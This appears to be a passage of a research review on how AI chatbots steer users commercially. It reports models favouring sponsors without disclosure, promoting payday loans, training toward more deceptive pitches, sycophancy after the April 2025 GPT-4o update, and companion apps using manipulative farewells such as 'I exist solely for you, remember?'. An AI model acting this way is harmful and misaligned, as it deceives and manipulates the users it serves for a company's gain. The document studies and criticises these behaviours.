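The $1 test is also a weak measure of satisfaction. Between 61% and 70% of each group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot study almost everyone preferred $2. Most people evidently cared little about the book they had chosen, whoever had influenced the choice. They also decided between the book and the money minutes after the sales talk, before reading a page. They resemble Maya, who is pleased with her worthless language course until its appeal fades. A good sales talk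 makes people willing to give up more for a book whether or not they will enjoy it, so successful steering would produce the similar results seen across the groups. A better test would have been to ask participants a month later whether they had read the book and liked it.

The change after participants learned the truth is more informative. The number of people keeping their book fell by about a seventh in the persuasion groups but barely changed in the search group. These averages include people who had not chosen a sponsored book, so the fall among those who had was probably larger. Some participants evidently thought less of their choice once they knew how the chatbot had influenced it, but most of those who had initially kept their book still wanted it.

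The bookshop experiment therefore shows large-scale hidden influence, which is harm in the process in Akbulut and colleagues' terms. It does not establish whether the people influenced lost anything, which would be harm in the outcome.

In an experiment they describe on the website ProMarket, Amit Zac and Michal Gal tested whether shoppers lose money when chatbots help them. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget. One shopper who wanted a black T-shirt was told that a slightly more expensive one "might save you in the long run".

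People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search. The difference was largest with the chatbot told to upsell, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The clothes they bought did not have better Amazon ratings. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since a more expensive shirt may last longer, but this result is closer to a measured loss than anything in the bookshop experiment.

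Spending rose even with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which nobody had told to upsell. Zac and Gal attribute this to the models' tendency to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. That part of the increase could come from the technology rather than a commercial motive, because the models learned from text in which famous brands appear more often.

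### How far models favour a sponsor

While Salvi and colleagues ordered the chatbot to sell, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left more to the judgement of the 23 models it tested. In the main test, the system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site with sponsors. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable unsponsored one at about half the price.

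According to the April version of the paper, which the researchers revised in August, most models favoured the sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time. The rates were lower for users whose jobs and circumstances suggested they were poor, ranging from 0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 80% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27%.

To find out what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission. They described each model's behaviour with an equation:

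log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

The log-odds rise with the probability. Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the share of the price that the site earns as commission. The number α measures how strongly the model favours the sponsor regardless of the money involved, β measures how much it responds to the user's loss, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's gain.

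If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the difference is a tenth of the wealth of a user with $7,000, but a thousandth for a user with $700,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the flight less often to the poorer user. Most models did this, but their recommendations varied less consistently with the commission. They seem to have favoured the sponsored flight mainly because they were told that a sponsor existed, and much less because they calculated what the company would earn. However, some models already recommended it so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

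Treating rich and poor users differently resembles personalised pricing. A site could charge everyone the same prices and still collect more from users who sound rich, because its chatbot would show them the expensive flight. The gap was wider in models that reasoned step by step before answering, mainly because they recommended the sponsored flight more often to rich users. Even when users could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

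Other tests produced different rankings. In one, the user named the airline she wanted, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In another, the user asked for help with a maths problem, and the model's sponsors sold study services. In a third, the user was in financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost. In the last two tests, the researchers told the model to promote the sponsors when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so it had grounds to refuse.

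| Model | Did not disclose the sponsorship of a flight it brought up | Promoted a study service | Promoted payday loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65–74% | 39% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–99% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35–38% | 47% | At least 60% |

Claude almost never promoted the loans but also almost never disclosed a sponsor. Grok, which favoured sponsors most strongly in the main test, disclosed them most often. Every model solved the maths problem, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor.

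These differences suggest that a chatbot's behavior depends on its developer's training as well as on the commercial instruction it receives. That training does not simply reflect the developer's revenue model. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet its Gemini 3 Pro never recommended the expensive flight to users who seemed poor. But training offers less protection when an operator orders a chatbot to sell. When Salvi and colleagues did so, Claude and Gemini sold sponsored books about as well as the other models.

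An operator can also tell a model to consider only the customer's interest. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped completely. Against this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on twelve models, ten of them new to the comparison. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. The replication also shows that grading errors can greatly distort such percentages. In the first attempt, one rate was measured at 4.7%, when the true figure was many times higher, because the AI model classifying the answers reached its output limit before giving a verdict.

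Maier and colleagues also found that asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation cut the sponsored flight's share from 47% to 1% in ten models and from 53% to zero in the other two. A table puts a $600 flight beside a $1,300 one, which makes the expensive one hard to recommend. But this defence helps only people who think to ask for a table, and most of the bookshop's customers did not suspect anything. The researchers do not expect price comparison to protect people in financial distress from payday loans.

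### Advertisements without an instruction to sell

In all these tests, researchers rather than companies supplied the sales instructions. The little evidence on real advertising in ChatGPT is reassuring. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one audit, which found that the ads appeared below the answers and separate from their text.

An advertisement can influence a model even when nobody has told the model to sell. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers asked 12 models to choose treatments for 33 patient cases written by doctors. Sometimes they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case and kept everything else the same.

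The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. When they explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement only 30% of the time.

The advertisements often changed which of several suitable treatments the model recommended, but they did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs or unsupported supplements. When the model switched between suitable treatments, a doctor checking its answer would find nothing wrong. If the advertised drug cost more, patients or insurers would pay the difference, but the researchers did not measure costs or follow what happened to prescriptions.

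A company that wants to keep advertising out of its chatbot's answers therefore has to keep advertisements out of the model's input, as well as separate them from the answers on the screen. An outsider who sees only the screen cannot check whether the input is free of advertisements, but the company can check by running the same questions with and without the advertisement, as the Mount Sinai researchers recommend.

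### What labels achieve

A natural remedy is to disclose the sponsorship. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels together reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a fall small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure may still reduce sponsored choices, since the plausible effects range from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4, and the two groups took part in different months. But even a 15-point fall would reverse less than half of the increase caused by the instruction to persuade.

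Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took the label as a fact about the book and kept trusting the chatbot's advice. A label on a web page separates an advertisement from the material around it, but in a conversation the same chatbot recommends the sponsored book and disparages the others, which carry no label.

People may not notice the label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for writing and planning tasks. Some used a version without advertisements, some used one that worked products into its answers, and some used one that also added a small "Sponsored" link. About half of the people shown the link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Some tried to manage the advertising by asking the chatbot, for example, to stop showing it, and more people did this than clicked the link.

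Many participants noticed the products but took them for ordinary suggestions. They rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more helpful and credible than answers without any, but trusted the chatbot less when the advertisements were labelled. The study used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and each version had only about 30 users per model, so the ratings are imprecise. If the ratings are right, a company that labels its advertisements honestly loses some of its users' trust, which gives it a reason to make the label easy to miss.

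The content of a disclosure matters as well as its visibility. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent notice that the content was AI-generated made no difference, with support rising by 13.1 points. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

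This is the strongest evidence that disclosure can work, but it may not carry over to shopping. People who distrust an argument about a policy can keep the opinion they already had, whereas shoppers who distrust an assistant still have to choose a book and may know only what it told them about the alternatives. The bookshop's warning was also vaguer, since it did not reveal the chatbot's instructions. Even specific warnings don't always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, labels on a flattering chatbot, including one warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, changed what users thought of it but did not weaken its effect on them.

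Current rules mostly require the kinds of disclosure that had the least effect in these experiments. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for advertisements on online platforms, requiring platforms to tell users that they are seeing an advertisement, who is behind it and why they are seeing it. As the researchers describe the rules, neither would require a company to show shoppers its chatbot's instruction to persuade them.

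A rule could require companies to disclose the sales instructions they give their chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices and that a company could describe its aims falsely, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Participants who read the instructions judged the campaign more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. Few companies would volunteer to publish their instructions, but a company that had to might write milder ones.

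Ordinary labels could change companies' behaviour in a similar way, even if they barely change what shoppers choose. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the advertisement was labelled "Sponsored", their preference shifted towards placing it at the end of the answer. A labelling rule would thus give companies a reason to move advertisements out of the advice and to the end, where they are easier to recognise. It would not stop a chatbot from favouring the sponsor in its advice. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose separating recommendations from commercial goals altogether, auditing system prompts, or restricting the sales techniques that shopping assistants may use.

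Labels may also fail to reach the buyer when an AI agent shops for her, because the agent collects offers from other companies' software and she sees only what it passes on. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 6,499 paid items that such software returned to agents and found an explicit sponsored label on 9.3% of them. Only about one in 175 of the services they checked carried advertising. They propose a standard marking that the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes. This would ensure that the label reaches the buyer, but after the bookshop experiment there is little reason to expect it to make her resist the sales talk.

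## Models trained to please: GPT-4o and the simulated market experiments

In the bookshop experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to sell. A chatbot can also learn to win people over without being instructed to, because developers train their models partly on people's approval. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than tell them what is true or useful.

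### How training on approval works

A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text and then refines its answers. Refining them on approval typically takes four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People choose the answer they prefer, or another model plays their part.
3. The developer's software adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen one become more likely.
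4. The process repeats with thousands of other requests.

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell home-made candles. One possible answer is that this is a brave decision, with an offer to draft her resignation letter. Another is a question about how many candles she would have to sell each month to pay her rent. The people who choose between these answers spend a minute deciding and never learn how her business went.

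Even a slight preference for the flattering answer adds up. Let p be the share of the model's answers that flatter, and q the probability that people choose a flattering answer over a frank one. If the model writes two answers each time and learns to copy the mix of winners, the new share is:

p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If half of the answers flatter at first and people prefer the flattering one 55% of the time, the share of flattering answers rises to 52.5% after one round of training and 73% after ten. If people preferred the flattering answer only 45% of the time, the share would fall at the same pace. Training on approval therefore does harm only where people approve of the wrong thing, but it can produce flattery that nobody asked for.

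Falsehoods can spread in the same way when people cannot check them. A shopper comparing two descriptions of a watch case may prefer the one that mentions soft silicone, whether or not the case contains any. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces such problems to an objective that rewards changing people's beliefs without specifying how the model should do so. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) review earlier research that found that sycophancy comes partly from data on people's preferences, and that training on such data can make models more convincing without making them more correct.

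### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

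The table illustrates this with invented scores for the two answers to Nadia. The total is the quality score plus the approval score times its weight.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval has weight 0.5 | Total if approval has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

Raising the weight shifts training from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one, although quality still counts for as much as before. Facebook's 2018 formula had a similar effect on which posts ranked first.

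Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

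OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over it, even when users' ratings were good.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Spec has a section against sycophancy, but it evidently did not protect users when the training rewarded something else.

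This episode only partly fits the claim about profit. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so advertising revenue cannot have been the cause. Users' approval is not income either, though a company has reason to expect that people who like a chatbot will keep using it and perhaps subscribe. An honest mistake explains the events well, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But the fault was also embarrassing, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about it. He also quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The quick repair therefore doesn't show whether the company would have acted as fast on a less visible fault that users liked.

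### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

The withdrawn GPT-4o update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and on descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. The models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49% more often than people did.

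The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly, because a model choosing at random would side with the writer 50% of the time.

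The researchers then measured how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

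| Rating | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.04 points | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 points | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | about +0.5 points | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | about +0.6 points | +13% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, and many described it as objective or fair. They could see that it agreed with them but apparently did not think this was a reason to discount its advice. In two further experiments, participants read a response to an imaginary quarrel. Responses that took the participant's side had similar effects, and telling people that a response came from an AI did not weaken its influence on their judgement.

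According to an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People preferred the chatbot that took their side to the one that condemned them, but the experiments didn't include a balanced adviser, which people might have liked just as much as the flatterer.

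Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, which gives developers little reason to reduce it. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't record whether they did. Still, the participants' ratings would mislead a company that trained on them. Nadia gives the answer about her candles a thumbs-up because she likes it, and she is unlikely to change that rating when she later regrets following the advice.

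The 11 models also came from companies that earn money in different ways. Some sell subscriptions, while others, such as Meta, let anyone download their models. Since the models were sycophantic on average despite these differences, training on approval looks like a better explanation than any particular way of earning money. Testing this more firmly would require training the same model with and without users' ratings.

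### "Moloch's Bargain"

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran that kind of comparison for sellers, politicians and influencers. The title refers to *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou compared messages from two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training the models on an audience's choices.

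The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In each market, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters.

For every training item, the model wrote two messages and the audience voted. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to produce the winner. The software minimises this quantity:

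L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)]

Here a is the source, such as a product description, m* is the winning message together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability the model assigns to m*. E is the average over all items. The quantity shrinks as the winning messages become more probable.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages:

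L₂ = L₁ − λE[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The tᵢ are the 20 characters' comments, and λ is their weight (here 1). Unlike a vote, which shows only which pitch won, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked. Neither formula has a term for whether a pitch is true.

Both methods made the messages more successful on average. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check every test message for problems. The table shows the share it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

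| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
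| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The problems increased in nine of the ten rows. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter under text feedback while its posts became more popular.

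The relative changes sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, but this was an increase from 9 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be due to chance.

The labels are also stronger than what the checks measured. "Disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source, true or false. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. "Populism" meant phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which human politicians use freely.

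### The headline figures and the test with people

The paper's summary links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests, 6.3 points above an even split. The two figures also come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama gained 6.3 points and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%.

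The election figures combine results from different models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures (7.5 points more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement) all describe the same model and method. Comparing sales and election figures within a single model and method leaves the direction of the results unchanged, but makes the trade-off in sales look milder.

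El and Zou also tested whether real people agreed with the simulated shoppers. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them. The result is therefore less certain than the reported odds of about 1 in 6,000 suggest.

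This test supports the claim that training on simulated shoppers makes pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show that falsehoods caused the improvement. Text feedback added only about three misleading pitches per thousand to Llama's output, while the trained model won about 59 more contests per thousand than an evenly matched model would. Unless the checks missed most of the deception, nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier wording. In that case, a company could filter out unsupported claims and still keep most of the extra sales.

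The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models again became more successful. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

A training run takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so even a small seller could afford it. Companies that rent out models can refuse to run the training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

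### Optimisation or competition

El and Zou blame "market competition" for these results, but their training involves little of it. The same model writes both messages that the audience votes on, and no honest seller loses customers to a rival that exaggerates. The experiment shows an effect of optimisation, meaning training towards a measure of success. A monopolist that trained its chatbot on customers' choices could expect the same results. To show an effect of competition, researchers would have to keep the training the same and vary the number of rivals.

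No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared in 2026, but related experiments bear on both parts of the question. The results on optimisation are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents, including some trained to maximise their own financial gain. However, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in how often a model lied after 50 steps of training towards a business goal, with the rate rising by only 2 percentage points. Fifty steps may be too few to show an effect, but El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning took only about 64 steps.

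The best evidence on rivalry without training comes from Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They built markets from real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and first ran every tool on every question to learn what it could answer. An AI seller wrote each tool's description, and AI buyers chose tools from the descriptions alone. In each of 19 rounds, the sellers could see their rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The researchers told the sellers only that they should try to be chosen more often and could rewrite their descriptions.

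All five models that the researchers used as sellers came to promise more in their tool descriptions, including data that the tools usually failed to return. Four of the models mostly added claims supported by the evidence they had, and buyers kept choosing tools that worked. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, invented features and copied the wording of the most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what random choice would achieve.

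A seller can copy a successful liar only if it has a rival, so this part of the harm depends on competition. However, the researchers never ran a market with a single seller, where some of the exaggeration might also have appeared. In shorter runs, the Gemini sellers exaggerated more when told that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen, and only mildly when one sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned. The effect of commercial pressure also depended on the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated only mildly even when the researchers stressed revenue.

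In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents lied more often when the rules explicitly allowed deception, but they did not win more often. Strong models without step-by-step reasoning won 80% of contests when the rules did not mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it. El and Zou note that real customers might also penalise invented claims, because real customers know things that a simulated audience does not.

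Competition can also change whose approval a model learns from. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) started with identical models and trained them on simulated feedback from different political audiences. The models' answers to survey questions drifted apart, but feedback from a shared population largely prevented this. If rival chatbots attracted politically different users and each company trained only on its own users' ratings, each group could end up with a chatbot that agreed with it. A monopolist that pooled everyone's ratings would avoid this problem, but its chatbot could still flatter its users.

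Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that rivalry between AI companies has instead given them strong reasons to build better tools for controlling their models. Four of the five sellers in Tang and colleagues' markets showed restraint even though exaggeration could have won them more customers, which is consistent with his argument. But the experiments do not show why those models held back, and the buyers had no way to reward them for it.

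## Companion apps that try to stop users leaving

Companion apps sell conversation with an AI character who plays a friend, a romantic partner or a sympathetic listener. Sycophancy helps make such a character pleasant company. When users say goodbye, some characters also plead with them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often popular apps do this, whether it works and what risks it might pose to the companies.

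### How the apps earn money

Replika gives each user one companion, and about half of its users have a romantic relationship with theirs, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let people choose from many characters, and users created most of those on Character.AI.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three reward a company for keeping people engaged. Many users eventually drift away, which gives companies another reason to try to keep them.

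However, longer conversations don't always make a company more money, because every reply uses computing power. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. An app that shows advertisements gains from an extra message if the advertisements earn more than the reply costs. A subscriber pays the same fee however long she talks, so an extra ten minutes loses the company money unless it makes her less likely to cancel. Advertising therefore gives a company a more direct reason to prolong a conversation than subscriptions do.

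### The audit of 1,200 goodbyes

An app can respond to a goodbye by urging the user to stay, but many people close the window without saying one. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections contained a farewell such as "gtg" (got to go). The share passed 50% in very long conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, which then received a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative and sorted these into six tactics.

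| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The companion offers to show a selfie it took today | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
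| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the earlier subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The apps differed widely in how often they manipulated people:

| App | Manipulative replies | Advertisements at the time | Premium extras at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
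| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, which the researchers chose as a contrast, would lower it to 31%. Advertising does not explain the differences well, since the three apps with ads had the two highest rates and the lowest rate of the five.

The audit cannot show what causes the pleading. Developers may have instructed the models to do it, training for engagement may have produced it, or the models may be imitating possessive lovers in romantic fiction. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and other users may have written some of these characters. Users who choose a jealous character may want it to object when they leave.

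### What Flourish can prove

Flourish describes itself as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy". It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The researchers predicted that it would not manipulate users who were leaving, and none of its 200 replies did.

With 200 replies, Flourish's true rate in conversations of this kind is unlikely to exceed about 1.5%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Flourish and even Chai. The result shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't try to stop users leaving. It also counts against the idea that language models inevitably plead because they learned from human writing, since Flourish runs on a language model too.

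Flourish is only one app, so it is weak evidence about the effect of revenue models. It differs from the other apps in its purpose and legal form as well as in how it earns money, and any of these could explain the result. Begging people to stay would defeat the purpose of a wellness app, however it was funded. Replika is the closest comparison because it also offers a single supportive companion, and 31% of its replies were manipulative. But many people treat Replika as a partner, and in fiction, partners protest more than wellness coaches do when someone leaves.

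A better test would follow one app as its source of income changed. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025, after the audit, so a second audit could show whether its rate had risen from 26.5%. That comparison would be imperfect because the company also replaced its models and added content filters. Auditing many wellness apps, some with advertisements and some without, would help separate the effect of an app's purpose from the effect of how it makes money.

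### Why people stay after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye, as the researchers had told them to. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics. People could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app. They rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app and whether the company deserved to be sued. The table shows the two sets of results side by side.

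| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclined to quit | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |

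Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most effective was a hint that Jessie had "one more thing" to say, which produced the study's headline result that activity rose up to fourteenfold. The multiple is so high because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. On average, the hint produced between three and four extra messages and about 80 extra seconds.

The hint worked mainly by making people curious, and everyone in that group whose later messages the researchers examined wanted to know what Jessie had to say. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain the extra messages under all five tactics but not the extra time, probably because people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt made no measurable difference, though few people would feel guilty about leaving Jessie 15 minutes after they met. These explanations are less certain than the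 rise in activity, because the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies but not people's feelings.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had responded to a manipulative message. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave, but a company that only counted messages would mistake it for more interest in its product.

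In the second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship. People who received it reported about as much enjoyment as those who got a neutral goodbye. An 80-second delay is a small harm, but a daily one would add up to eight hours a year if people never learned to ignore the hint. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the hint would keep working, or how it affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

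### Why the costs might not stop the practice

Readers of the imaginary exchange considered all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to hold the company legally responsible. Pressure to respond also made them more inclined to quit and to warn others. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not measurably increase any of these three reactions. A company could drop the rude tactics, keep the hint and avoid most of the backlash.

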